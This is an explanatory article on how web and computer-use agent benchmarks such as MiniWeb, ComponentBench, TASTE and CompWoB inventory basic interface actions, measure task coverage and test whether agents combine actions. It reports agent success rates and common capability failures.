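The profiles also cover reasoning. All ten agents were worse at counting the items on a page that met a condition than at reading a value, and eight were worse at finding the largest or smallest value. Both tasks can require an agent to remember what it has seen while it scrolls or changes pages.

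Results in some families correlated with whole-task success far more closely than results in others. Pham-Dinh and colleagues ranked the agents by task success and by their results in each family. The rank correlation was 0.96 for selecting options but only 0.21 for text entry (1 would mean identical rankings). Some correlation is expected, since an agent has to pass the required selections to complete a task. The same is true of text entry, yet an agent's text-entry score is a poor guide to its overall rank. With only ten agents, these correlations are rough.

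Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested no frontier models because of the cost and their focus on small open-weight models. MiniWeb's results therefore don't show whether dragging is also the weakest ability of leading agents.

### How ComponentBench reached 97 components

Guan and colleagues started from components, the reusable pieces of an interface that developers use to build websites, such as date pickers and pop-up menus. They combined the component lists of six major libraries with a guide from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards. The guide describes common controls and how they should behave. Different libraries offer their own versions of the same control, so the researchers defined 97 types that apply across libraries and grouped them into 14 families.

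GPT-5.2 Pro wrote 30 task specifications for each type, or 2,910 in total, with roughly equal numbers meant to be easy, medium and hard. Claude Code turned them into working pages, almost all of which use one of three libraries. A person then performed every task twice. The team used these runs to find and repair broken tasks, and to compare agents with a human on each task. The tasks are short, and each took the person 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds on average.

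One of the hard tasks has a page with three similar small tables, labelled Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter the Invoices table to show late payments in euros and click the button that applies the filters. The task tests the use of a filterable table, and it includes the other two tables because an agent that can operate a filter may still filter the wrong table.

A person would set the payment status in the Invoices table to Late, set the currency to EUR and click that table's own Apply button. The grader checks the state of the page and passes the attempt only if the Invoices table has the correct filters applied and the other tables have none. Several mistakes leave the page looking almost right.

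| Final state of the page | Result |
|---|---|
| Late and EUR applied to Invoices, other tables unfiltered | Pass |
| Late and EUR selected in Invoices, but Apply not clicked | Fail, because the filters have not taken effect |
| Late and EUR applied to Payouts | Fail, because it is the wrong table |
| Late applied to Invoices, but no currency chosen | Fail, because one filter is missing |
| Invoices filtered correctly, but Orders filtered too | Fail, because the agent changed a table it should have left alone |

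Every task specification lists wrong states that resemble the right one, so that the grader will reject them. A grader that looked only for the words "Late" and "EUR" on the page could pass all the failures in the table except the one with no currency chosen. An agent's own screenshot can also mislead it, since the screenshot may show both selections before the agent has applied them.

### Sliders, splitters and other small gestures

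Guan and colleagues ran six general models and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate interfaces, on all 2,910 tasks. The six general models' average success ranged from 91.6% for the family that includes buttons, links and tabs to 47.7% for dragging and dropping. These averages combine four ways of observing and controlling the page, and scores depended heavily on which one was used.

Some of the hardest components for agents took people only one or two steps. Agents passed 24.4% of the tasks that involved resizing table columns, 38.3% of those with a window splitter (the movable divider between two panels), and 39.9% of those with a two-handled slider. The researchers found no component that was easy for agents but hard for people.

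Some controls are difficult for agents even though they require no dragging. Agents passed only 53.1% of the tasks with a browser's standard drop-down menu, which took people an average of 1.4 steps. An evaluator who selected only components that seem hard for people would probably have left this menu out.

Comparing an agent's step count with a person's also shows how directly the agent works. Working from screenshots, Google's Gemini 3 Flash completed 85.4% of the tasks, but only 65.0% within the number of steps the person had taken. The other successes took extra steps, which add time and expense in real use.

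A pass rate for a component doesn't explain why agents fail on it, so Guan and colleagues also used a program to classify 8,864 failed attempts by five models. In the largest group, 20.2% of the failures, the agent found the right slider or meter but couldn't set it to the required value. In another 19.9%, the agent lost something temporary, such as an open menu or a text selection, before finishing with it. In 11.6%, the agent never confirmed its choice, as when an agent sets filters but doesn't click Apply.

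These percentages are less reliable than the pass rates. The program first assigned each component a likely cause, such as poor adjustment for sliders, and changed it only if the trajectory indicated a different one. When a separate model reviewed 20 selected cases, it changed the cause in five. The categories are useful for deciding which trajectories to read first, but they don't measure precisely how common each fault is.

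Agents can fail dragging tasks for very different reasons. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a server's load meter to 42%. The bar was only about 100 pixels wide, so each pixel was worth about one percentage point, and the agent ran out of steps with the meter at roughly 28%. In another, GPT-5 mini had to move the role "Editor" from one list to another, but it grabbed the row above and moved "Admin" instead. It later moved "Editor" too but never put "Admin" back, so the final list was wrong. In a third, GPT-5.4 mini misread the required order of some cards, concluded that they were already correct and never attempted a drag.

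All three would lower a dragging score, but only the first is clearly a problem with controlling the gesture. More practice at dragging might help with the load meter but not with the misread cards.

Guan and colleagues found that in most slider and meter failures, the agent reached the right control but couldn't set its value. Pham-Dinh and colleagues found the same pattern in MiniWeb with different pages and almost entirely different models, which makes the pattern more credible than either result alone.

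Larger models were better at these gestures but still failed often. Working from screenshots, GPT-5.4 passed 63% of the drag-and-drop tasks. Guan and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 from screenshots on a harder suite of 912 new tasks, focused on the kinds of component that had given agents trouble, and it passed 65.4%. Both models are now well behind the best available, so these results don't show how well the leading agents of late 2026 can drag.

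### Choices that shape a list

The choices researchers make when compiling an inventory of actions affect the scores, starting with the source of the list. A list drawn from existing tasks leaves out any action those tasks don't include, unless someone adds it, as Pham-Dinh and colleagues did by hand. Drawing the list from component libraries brings in rare controls, but it doesn't show how often people use them.

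ComponentBench gives every component type 30 tasks, so a two-handled slider counts as much as a button. Its family of buttons, links and tabs has ten types and 300 tasks, while the drag-and-drop family has four types and 120 tasks. If ComponentBench had divided dragging into ten types, agents that are weak at dragging would score lower overall with no change in their ability. Scores for separate families are safer to interpret than the overall average, which depends on how many types the benchmark distinguishes.

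The two lists also divide actions differently. MiniWeb separates its ten form actions by purpose, such as booking, paying or cancelling. ComponentBench separates actions by control, with different entries for a date picker, a text box and a drop-down menu. If an agent fails MiniWeb's booking action, an evaluator knows that it couldn't complete a booking but may not know which field caused the failure. A failure on ComponentBench's date picker shows which control the agent had trouble with, but not whether it could otherwise have booked a room.

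There is no standard size for a basic action. The skills in *CUA-Skill* (2026), a library of reusable procedures for desktop agents, take 3.75 interface actions on average and up to 20. More can go wrong in a longer action, so the cause of a failure is harder to identify. Faults are easier to find in very short actions, but results on them are weaker evidence of whether an agent can do useful work. An action probably needs dividing if two of its failures wouldn't usually call for the same repair.

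The nine actions that Pham-Dinh and colleagues dropped included moving an object by dragging it and panning a map, each of which annotators had used only twice. This left just two dragging actions, filtering with a slider and drawing a signature. The researchers had good reason to drop actions with too few tasks to score, but they had added rare actions because other benchmarks neglected them, and removing some for being rare brought back part of that problem. Writing more tasks for those actions would have avoided this but required more annotation. ComponentBench also has gaps, since it excludes CAPTCHA-like tasks and can't cover every control that a company builds for its own site.

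An inventory made for a different purpose can look completely different. *WeaveBench* (2026) tests whether agents can combine graphical programs with the command line, so it divides its 19 operations by which of the two they require. For example, comparing several panels of a debugger, a tool for finding faults in code, requires the graphical interface, while reading a database's detailed timings requires a command or code. *WeaveBench* uses the list to check the benchmark's design, and each of its 114 tasks contains at least one operation of each kind.

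Other researchers list mental abilities instead of controls. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) lists seven, chosen to be distinct and to cover the failures reported in earlier studies. PrimBench also lists seven, including planning, patience and verification, which means checking that an action had its intended effect. In one type of PrimBench test, the page displays "Saved" although the site has discarded the change. An agent that clicks the right button without checking whether the change was saved would fail this test, even though it would pass a test of buttons.

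## Measuring how much of the possible work a task set covers

An inventory of basic actions can show what a set of tasks leaves out as well as what an agent can't do. Coverage is the share of a stated range of work, software or action combinations that the tasks include. If R is the list of everything in the range, and H is the part of that list that appears in at least one task, then:

coverage = (number of items in H) / (number of items in R)

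The tasks determine H, but someone has to choose R, and that choice can greatly change the measured coverage. MiniWeb's 369 tasks include all 37 of its basic actions, so they cover 100% of that list. If each task had three actions, the same tasks would cover less than 1% of the possible three-action sequences.

### Occupations and software

Coverage of occupational work is usually measured as a share of the tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of jobs and the tasks they involve. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) counts 18,796 task statements for 923 occupations in one version of the database. Many describe physical work, so evaluators filter the list. That study kept only tasks that people do on a computer more than monthly, in occupations that mainly use computers, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya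 and colleagues, 2026) used a looser filter and kept 5,806 tasks in 743 occupations. A benchmark that matched 200 tasks on each list would cover 9.4% of the shorter list and 3.4% of the longer one.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to O\*NET's categories. The benchmarks together covered 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills. The domain percentages are all multiples of 1/23, and O\*NET has 23 job families, so 56.5% means 13 job families, not 56.5% of occupations. The 23 families include manufacturing and other physical work that an agent in a browser can't do.

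A single matching task is enough to cover a family, so a benchmark's size is a poor guide to its coverage. A sample of 300 tasks from WebShop covered two families, while the 220 tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, covered 11. Labelling errors can inflate the count, because a few wrong labels could add a family that no task tests. People agreed with the model's labels on about 90% of the 90 examples they checked.

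*OSWorld 2.0* also assigns wages to its tasks. GPT-5.5 helped write rules that link keywords, programs and typical activities to major groups in the official US classification of occupations. A program scores each task against these rules, picks the best-matching group, and labels the match as high, medium or low confidence. Low-confidence tasks usually involve generic work, such as managing files, that could belong to several occupations.

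By this wage-based measure, document preparation has the largest share of the benchmark's economic value, at 23.8%, followed by software and databases at 17.8% and finance and operations analysis at 16.3%. By number of tasks, however, research, education and creative production together make up over 40% of the benchmark. Neither measure shows how much of an occupation's work the benchmark covers. A few tasks matched to a large occupation can add a lot to the wage total while testing little of what people in that occupation do.

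Measuring software coverage requires a list of the programs in scope, such as those a company has installed. The evaluator must also decide whether to count a program only when a task requires it or whenever an agent uses it. In OSWorld 2.0, 64.8% of tasks need at least two programs or services, judging by the tasks' instructions and setup. Also counting those that agents used during their attempts raises the figure to 75.9%. The lower figure is safer to report because the higher one depends on which agents made the attempts.

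### Single actions and sequences

For single actions, the denominator is the inventory. Simple coverage gives as much credit for an action that appears once as for one that appears in every task, so Pham-Dinh and colleagues also calculated an effective number of actions. If pᵢ is action i's share of all the actions in a benchmark, then:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally frequent actions have an effective number of 4. If one action makes up 97% of the total and the other three make up 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2.

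Pham-Dinh and colleagues excluded reporting an answer from their list of actions, leaving 36. The four older benchmarks they examined used 25 of these between them, but the effective number per benchmark ranged from 3.4 for WebShop to 9.6 for WebArena. MiniWeb's automatically generated practice examples had an effective number of 32.8. Its human-written tasks are spread less evenly across the actions. Creating a record through a form appears 80 times, and signing a document by typing a name appears three times.

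The list of possible action sequences is much longer than the list of single actions. If the 37 actions can follow one another in any order, including repeats, there are 37² = 1,369 ordered pairs and 37³ = 50,653 ordered triples. A task with three actions contains two adjacent pairs and one triple. Even if no pair or triple appears twice, a set of 369 such tasks covers only 738 pairs, or 54% of the total, and 369 triples, or 0.7%. MiniWeb's actual tasks average about two actions each, so they cover less.

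A task with k actions has k − 1 adjacent pairs, so longer tasks raise the count. In principle, one task of 1,370 actions could contain every pair, but it would be a poor test because an agent that failed early would never reach most of the pairs.

### Methods from software testing

Software testers faced this problem long before AI agents did. Memon, Soffa and Pollack, in *Coverage Criteria for GUI Testing*, represent a program's graphical user interface (GUI) as an event-flow graph. Each event, such as clicking Copy, is a point in the graph. An arrow runs from one event to another if a user can perform the second immediately after the first. The graph supplies the denominator for three measures:

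- Event coverage requires the tests to perform every event at least once.
- Event-interaction coverage requires them to follow every arrow at least once.
- Length-n sequence coverage requires every sequence of n events that the arrows allow.

The graph removes many sequences that no user could perform. Memon and colleagues list seven parts of WordPad, a simple word processor, including the main window and the print dialog. These parts had 121 events in total, which would make 14,641 ordered pairs if any event could follow any other. But each dialog blocks the rest of the program until the user closes it, so most events in different parts can't follow one another directly. At most 3,851 pairs have both events in the same part, and many of those are impossible too. An evaluator could similarly trim MiniWeb's 1,369 pairs by removing those that no website or group of linked websites supports.

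Even after trimming, the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. In *GUI Interaction Testing*, Yuan, Cohen and Memon give the example of six drawing commands, which form 36 sequences of two but more than 60 million sequences of ten. They therefore use covering arrays, a method from combinatorial testing that selects a small set of tests containing every combination of a chosen size. For example, if a test has four steps and each step can be any of three events, there are 81 possible tests, but nine well-chosen ones include every ordered pair of events in every pair of positions.

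For tasks of three actions from a list of 37, covering every pair of actions in every pair of positions takes 1,369 tasks, compared with 50,653 to cover every possible sequence. If the actions are numbered from 0 to 36, one such set has a task for each choice of first action a and second action b, and the third action is the remainder after dividing a + b by 37. Any two actions in a task then determine the remaining one, so each pair of actions appears exactly once in each pair of positions.

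Testing pairs of steps can still miss faults that depend on earlier steps. Yuan, Cohen and Memon describe an error in FreeMind, a diagram program, that occurred when a user turned a node into a cloud, added a child node and then added a parent node. The last two steps alone didn't cause it, and neither did the full sequence if the user chose Undo just before the last step.

These methods apply only partly to agents. Memon and colleagues limited their criteria to interfaces with a fixed set of events and predictable results, whereas websites change and new messages can arrive partway through a task. More importantly, a software test runs a set sequence of events to check the program, while an agent test sets a goal and lets the agent choose the sequence. An agent may sort a list before filtering it when the task writer expected the reverse, or it may write code instead of doing either. The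 task set is then counted as covering an ordered pair of actions that the agent never performs.

An evaluator also learns less from a single test of an agent than from a single test of a predictable program, because an agent's results vary between attempts. An agent may also handle a pair of actions on one website but not on another.

### How TASTE builds tasks from tool sequences

Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, tried to widen the coverage of τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. In this benchmark, agents handle customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telecom company by calling tools, such as one that searches for direct flights. Task writers usually invent a situation and then work out which tools it requires. The TASTE method instead chooses a sequence of tools first and then writes a situation to fit it.

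To find sensible sequences, TASTE uses an n-gram model, which chooses each tool on the basis of the two before it. The model keeps one table of counts from plausible sequences and another from implausible ones. Let S⁺(t | c) and S⁻(t | c) be the smoothed frequencies of tool t after context c in the two tables. Apart from a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely tools, the probability of choosing t is:

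P(t | c) ∝ S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)

Gemini 3 Flash judges whether each new sequence could solve a realistic request, and its verdict is used to update the tables. This trains the n-gram model to avoid sequences such as changing a reservation after cancelling it. After 3,000 attempts, 86.7% of the n-gram model's airline sequences were judged plausible, compared with 6.7% of random ones.

TASTE then generates 2,000 sequences for each domain and groups similar ones by weighted edit distance, the lowest total cost of turning one sequence into another. Inserting or deleting a tool costs 1. Replacing a tool costs 0.33 if the new one does a similar job. If it does a different job, the cost is 0.66 when both tools only read data or both change it, and 1 otherwise. Take these two sequences:

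- get user details → search direct flights → update flights
- get user details → search one-stop flights → update baggage → send certificate

The distance is 1.66, the sum of 0.33 for replacing the search tool, 0.33 for replacing the update tool and 1 for adding the certificate. TASTE keeps the most central sequence in each group, which gives 50 sequences for the airline domain and 114 for each of the other domains.

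A language model writes a customer, a request and database records for each of these sequences of tool calls. In the task written for one ten-call sequence, a customer named Liam Cohen wants to move a delayed flight, add bags to another booking and claim a $50 certificate.

TASTE next checks that the task is solvable. A program confirms that the reference tool calls run, and a language model compares the request with the company's policy. An agent then attempts the task using the reference calls as hints, usually with some details hidden and their order shuffled.

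Keren and colleagues tested this last check on 136 original tasks that other researchers had already reviewed. Nearly all the tasks that passed were valid, but only 17 of the 136 were faulty to begin with. Judging by the rates reported for the shop, about two of its nine faulty tasks passed, so more faulty tasks could pass if faults are more common among generated tasks. Keren and colleagues also examined the 15 new tasks that no agent completed and found them all valid.

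The last step makes each task harder without changing the reference tool calls. In the harder version, Liam withholds his booking numbers, asks to pay with a card that isn't on file, claims a higher membership level than he has, and demands $150. The database also contains a similar booking to Newark that the agent could change by mistake. If a harder version fails the checks, TASTE tries a milder one, and keeps the original if that fails too. The 278 tasks cost $725 to generate.

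### What the diversity measures show

The new sequences are more varied on the paper's three main measures. For the airline, the average weighted edit distance between two sequences rose from 3.76 to 8.42. The type-token ratio is the number of different runs of tools divided by the total number of runs. Averaged over runs of two to six tools, it rose from 0.37 to 0.78. The entropy of tool use, which is higher when tools are used more evenly, rose from 2.60 to 3.50 bits.

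Much of this increase comes from length. The average airline solution grew from 2.84 tool calls to 11.36, and longer sequences can differ in more ways. The published entropy figures imply that the airline tasks use a set of 14 tools, which allows 196 pairs and 2,744 triples. The original tasks covered 20 pairs (10%) and 24 triples (0.9%), while the new ones cover 133 pairs (68%) and 333 triples (12%). But the type-token ratio for pairs rose only from 0.20 to 0.26, and in the shop tasks it fell from 0.15 to 0.12.

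Keren and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to write 100 airline sequences directly, and compared them with 100 TASTE sequences of the same lengths. TASTE's type-token ratio was much higher (0.84 compared with 0.49), but its average edit distance was only slightly higher (3.51 compared with 3.34). GPT-6 Luna used the tools a little more evenly. The researchers didn't check whether either set was plausible.

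### Why scores fell on the new tasks

Keren and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash's scores fell from 0.82–0.94 on the original tasks to 0.28–0.61 on the new ones. These ranges mix two measures. The 0.28 is an airline score on a stricter measure, which counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds on all three attempts. On that measure, the agent scored 0.68 on the original airline tasks. The table gives the ordinary success rates for each of the two models that played the customer.

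| Domain | Simulated customer | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Shop | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Shop | GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Telecom | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Telecom | GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The new tasks cover more of the possible work, require longer solutions, and have deliberately harder customers and data. Keren and colleagues ran two agents on the airline and shop tasks before and after making the customers and data harder, with Gemini 3 Flash as the customer. Success was 36–55% lower on the harder versions. With the same customer, Gemini 3 Flash's success as the agent fell by a total of 53% for the airline and 50% for the shop between the original tasks and the new ones.

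The last step alone could therefore explain nearly all of the fall. If it lowered success by only 36%, the new sequences would have reduced the shop score from 0.88 to about 0.69, and the harder customers and data would then have reduced it to 0.44. Even the first drop would include the effect of length, since success on the new tasks was 30% lower in the longer half than in the shorter half.

Wider coverage also appears to have had a small effect in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps and there is no simulated customer. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

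| Agent | Original tasks | New sequences | New sequences, made harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7 | 84.0 | 54.0 |

Three of the four agents did better on the new sequences than on the original tasks, and all four did much worse once the tasks were harder. The comparison with the original tasks is rough because there were only 24 of them and each agent ran once. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as targets when making the tasks harder, which may have exaggerated the drop in those two agents' performance.

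The evidence that awkward customers and misleading records cause failures is much stronger than the evidence that new combinations of tools do. However, the customer-service tasks spell out each step of the request before the last stage, which may hide some of the difficulty of unfamiliar combinations. To isolate the effect of coverage, an evaluator would need two sets of tasks that differ only in their combinations of tools, with equally long solutions and equally clear requests.

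### Covering combinations and sampling real use

A set of tasks that covers many combinations isn't necessarily typical of real use. It gives rare combinations about as much weight as common ones, while a proportional sample includes each as often as people request it. Let pᵢ be an agent's success rate on combination i, wᵢ that combination's share of real requests and K the number of combinations. The two approaches estimate different averages:

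average over combinations = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K

success in real use = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Suppose one of ten combinations accounts for 91% of requests and the other nine account for 1% each. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on the common combination and 40% of the time on each of the others would complete 90% of requests, but its success rate averaged equally across the ten combinations would be about 46%. The 90% is evidence of how much of the current work the agent would finish, and the 46% is evidence of how widely its ability extends. The separate results show which combinations need attention. A random sample of 100 requests would have a 37% chance of missing any given rare combination.

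TASTE's scores support claims about breadth. A language model judged whether each sequence was plausible, but not how often customers would need it. Some of the resulting requests are contrived, such as one in which a shop customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time because she accidentally closed it. Gemini 3 Flash's score of 0.44 on the new shop tasks therefore doesn't estimate how many real customers the model could help.

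Estimating success in real use requires data on how often each kind of work occurs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* notes that O\*NET sorts tasks into seven frequency categories, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". The US government also publishes employment and pay for each occupation, and Wang and colleagues used these figures to compare benchmarks with the labour market. Computer and mathematical work dominates the benchmarks but accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although the researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. A simple average of scores across all these benchmarks would therefore mostly reflect programming performance.

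Weights can't correct for tasks that are simpler than the work they represent. Wang and colleagues distinguish a task's relevance to an occupation from its representativeness, which depends on whether it has the scope, context and complexity of the real work. They found that 27.0% of the tasks they examined required only one skill.

Cleaning a set of real requests can also change how often each kind appears. MyPCBench started from users' requests but removed near-duplicates, which may include the most common requests. An evaluator with usage records could keep count of how often each request occurs, write several tasks for each important combination and weight the results by frequency. The same tasks would then provide both weighted and unweighted averages, as long as they resembled the requests people make.

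## Testing whether agents can combine actions they can already perform

An agent may reliably filter a table and export a file as separate tasks, yet fail when one task requires both. Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of actions that the agent can already perform separately. *CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for generating training tasks, adds that the agent must respect the dependencies between its actions and the state of the environment. An agent's results on an inventory of basic actions can predict its success on new tasks if it generalises well in this way, but otherwise high scores are weak evidence that it can complete longer tasks.

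### From the parts to a prediction

An agent will nearly always do worse on a combination than on its parts, because a longer task offers more chances to fail. The evaluator therefore needs to know how large a fall to expect. The independence prediction is the success rate expected if the parts succeeded or failed independently of one another. For k parts with success rates p₁ to p_k:

independence prediction = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

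Suppose an agent finds the right orders in a shop's records 95% of the time, filters them correctly 80% of the time and exports a file 90% of the time. Its predicted success rate on a task that requires all three steps is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 68%. If the agent completes 67% of such tasks, its error rates on the individual steps explain its failures. If it completes only 40%, something about combining the steps causes further failures, and more practice at filtering may not help.

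The evaluator should first measure how often the agent succeeds at each part of the task, using the same software, harness and style of instruction as in the whole task. The agent should attempt each part many times, because an agent that succeeds once may fail when it repeats the same task, as Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. Small errors in the measured rates also compound when the rates are multiplied to predict success on the whole task. For a task with eight parts, measuring each part's success rate as 95% instead of 90% raises the prediction from 43% to 66%.

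The next step is to combine these actions into tasks that the agent hasn't seen in training. *CUA-Master* (2026) includes a prompt for having a language model do this, and its rules would work equally well for a human task writer. The starting environment or an earlier action must supply whatever each action needs. The actions must form one coherent workflow, and a task that spans two programs must pass something, such as a file, between them. If no sensible combination exists, the model must report that instead of forcing one.

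The evaluator can then change one feature of the combinations at a time. They can test length by adding more parts of the same kinds. They can test order by changing either the sequence of actions or only the sequence in which the instruction mentions them. They can test dependence by comparing tasks whose parts don't affect each other, such as filtering a table and changing a profile picture, to tasks in which a later part uses an earlier result, such as filtering a table and exporting the filtered table.

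Another useful test is to give the agent the same parts one instruction at a time. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) reports such a test on phone agents, in which the researchers split combined instructions by hand. Every agent did notably better with the separate instructions, so the agents could perform many of the actions but had trouble managing the sequence. OS-Atlas, for example, often failed to detect that it had finished a part and should stop or move on.

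### CompWoB and the cost of combining easy tasks

*Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) introduced CompWoB, an early test of this kind built from the small artificial web pages of MiniWoB. Each of its 50 tasks joins two to eight MiniWoB tasks with phrases such as "and then". In one, the agent ticks some checkboxes, enters a password and closes a dialog box. The researchers mostly chose base tasks that earlier agents had found easy, so that failures would come from combining them.

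Prompted agents, one of the two kinds tested, used a general model, GPT-3.5, with worked examples in the prompt. Their average success rate fell from 94.0% on the base tasks to 24.9% on the combinations. If they had a 94% chance of completing each part, independent of the others, they would complete 88% of two-part combinations and 83% of three-part ones. Most combinations had only two or three parts, but even with eight parts the predicted rate would be 61% (0.94⁸).

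Fine-tuned agents used smaller models that the researchers had trained on demonstrations of the base tasks, but not of the combinations. Their average success rate fell from 85.4% on the base tasks to 54.8% on the combinations. This looks closer to the 62% (0.854³) that independence would predict, but the 85.4% average includes some very hard base tasks that the combinations rarely used. One fine-tuned agent, HTML-T5++, scored 100% on every base task that appeared in the 20 combinations of two easy parts. Independence would therefore predict 100% on those combinations, but the agent completed 73.9%. This gap is better evidence that combining tasks itself lowers success than the fall in either group's average, because poor performance on the base tasks can't explain it.

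The fall for prompted agents is harder to interpret because they faced the parts and the combinations under different conditions. On a base task, an agent's prompt could include examples of that task. On a combination, it had examples for at most the first two parts, and some agents had them for only one. Some of the fall therefore reflects missing examples. Furuta and colleagues chose this set-up deliberately, because nobody can prepare examples for every request a user might make.

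Using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 raised the best prompted agent's score from 28.7% to 56.0%. The table shows the GPT-4 agent's results for each kind of combination.

| Kind of combination | Number of tasks | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two easy parts | 20 | 71.5 |
| Three easy parts | 10 | 57.0 |
| Four to eight easy parts | 5 | 58.4 |
| One easy part and one of medium difficulty | 10 | 45.0 |
| Parts on different pages | 5 | 11.6 |

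The agent did about as well on tasks with four to eight parts as on tasks with three. The longest tasks consisted mainly of simple clicks on buttons, links and checkboxes. The agent had far more trouble with tasks that required moving between pages and never completed three of them, though there were only five such tasks.

Furuta and colleagues also changed the order in which the instructions listed the steps, but not the order in which agents had to perform them. For example, one instruction asked the agent to select an option and click Submit, "after clicking on the 'yes' button". Average success fell from 24.9% to 18.0% for the prompted agents and from 54.8% to 31.0% for the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned agents had learned from instructions that listed steps in the order to perform them, which may explain their larger drop. An evaluator who saw only the lower score might wrongly conclude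 that the agents couldn't perform the actions in the required order.

The independence prediction, which is the product of the base rates, was still useful for ranking the tasks, with a correlation of 0.69 with average success across the 50 combinations. Success also tended to be lower for longer instructions (correlation −0.58) and for pages with more deeply nested code (−0.43). These experiments date from mid-2023 and used models that are now several generations old, so the percentages don't show what current agents can do.

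### MiniWeb's close match, and what averages can hide

Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that combining actions on MiniWeb added almost no difficulty beyond that of the individual actions. Their ten small agents completed an average of 62% of tasks that needed one basic action. For tasks with n actions, average success stayed within 3.8 percentage points of 0.62ⁿ, which is 38% for two actions, 24% for three and 15% for four.

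A margin of 3.8 points is a tenth of a 38% prediction but about a quarter of a 15% prediction, so the match is less impressive for longer tasks than for shorter ones. The match also relies on a single average for all actions and agents, which can mislead even when the actions are independent of each other.

Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of its basic actions and succeeds at the other half 24% of the time, for an average of 62%. If every two-action task pairs an easy action with a hard one, the agent will complete 24% of the tasks. If half the tasks have two easy actions and the other half have two hard ones, it will complete 53%. Squaring the average gives an estimate of 38% in both cases.

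Averaging over agents creates a similar problem. If one agent succeeds at each action 90% of the time and another 34%, their average is also 62%. If success on each action is independent, they would complete 81% and 12% of two-action tasks, for an average of 46%, not the 38% predicted by squaring 62%. MiniWeb's ten agents differed in ability, so if each had performed as its own success rate predicted, their average would probably have been above 0.62ⁿ. The close match could therefore hide a modest drop in success when agents combine actions. A better calculation multiplies each agent's success rates for the particular actions in each task before averaging.

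The two benchmarks also measure the parts differently. A one-action task on MiniWeb takes place on a full website, where the agent has to find the right page, perform the action and recognise that it has finished, so the 62% already accounts for failures at any of these steps. A MiniWoB base task is a single small page with a very short instruction. Combining such tasks makes the page larger and lengthens the instruction from about nine tokens (words or pieces of words) to an average of 37, which adds difficulties that the test of the parts didn't include.

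Training may matter too. CompWoB's fine-tuned agents were trained only on single tasks, whereas MiniWeb's ten agents were either general models or models trained on whole web tasks.

### Better at single actions, no better at whole tasks

Pham-Dinh and colleagues directly tested the effect of practicing single actions. They generated 3,128 successful trajectories on 52 of MiniWeb's sites, nearly all showing one basic action. For each action, a language model wrote a short script that operated the page with mouse and keyboard events. They kept an attempt only if the page failed a check at the start and passed it at the end. They added 857 examples that joined two trajectories and 629 in which the agent made a mistake and corrected it. They then used the whole set to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model.

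The model was tested on 13 held-out sites, with 103 generated single-action tasks and 62 whole tasks written by people. It was also tested on three outside benchmarks: WebArena-Lite (a smaller version of WebArena) and the live benchmarks WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Single actions | Whole tasks | WebArena-Lite | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
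|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.3 | 38.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 | 17.9 |
| Trained on single actions | 80.3 | 39.2 | 20.3 | 32.8 | 8.6 |
| Untrained, with a planner | 54.0 | 45.2 | 30.7 | 59.9 | 21.8 |
| Trained on single actions, with a planner | 71.5 | 58.1 | 36.4 | 65.5 | 33.9 |

Training raised success on single actions by 25 points but left success on whole tasks almost unchanged, and scores on all three outside benchmarks fell. MiniWeb's tasks average about two actions, so if each action succeeded or failed independently, the whole-task success rate would be roughly the square of the single-action rate. That predicts 31% before training and 64% after. The untrained agent did better than its prediction, while the trained one fell 25 points short. This comparison is only approximate, partly because the single-action instructions name the action to perform and the whole-task instructions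 usually don't.

The trained agent often stopped too soon. Its median attempt fell from 18 steps to 9 on the held-out whole tasks and from 80 to 9 on WebVoyager. It had learned from examples that ended after one or two actions and tended to end real tasks at about the same point.

Early stopping wasn't the whole explanation, since an agent that keeps going also has to know what to do next. The researchers trained another version without the final step of each example, in which the agent declares that it has finished. This version used all 40 allowed steps in 96% of attempts but completed only 34.4% of the whole tasks. Some of those tasks require a final answer, which an agent without practice at finishing may fail to give. But on the 41 tasks that need no answer, it still did no better than the version that stopped early (39.8% compared with 41.5%).

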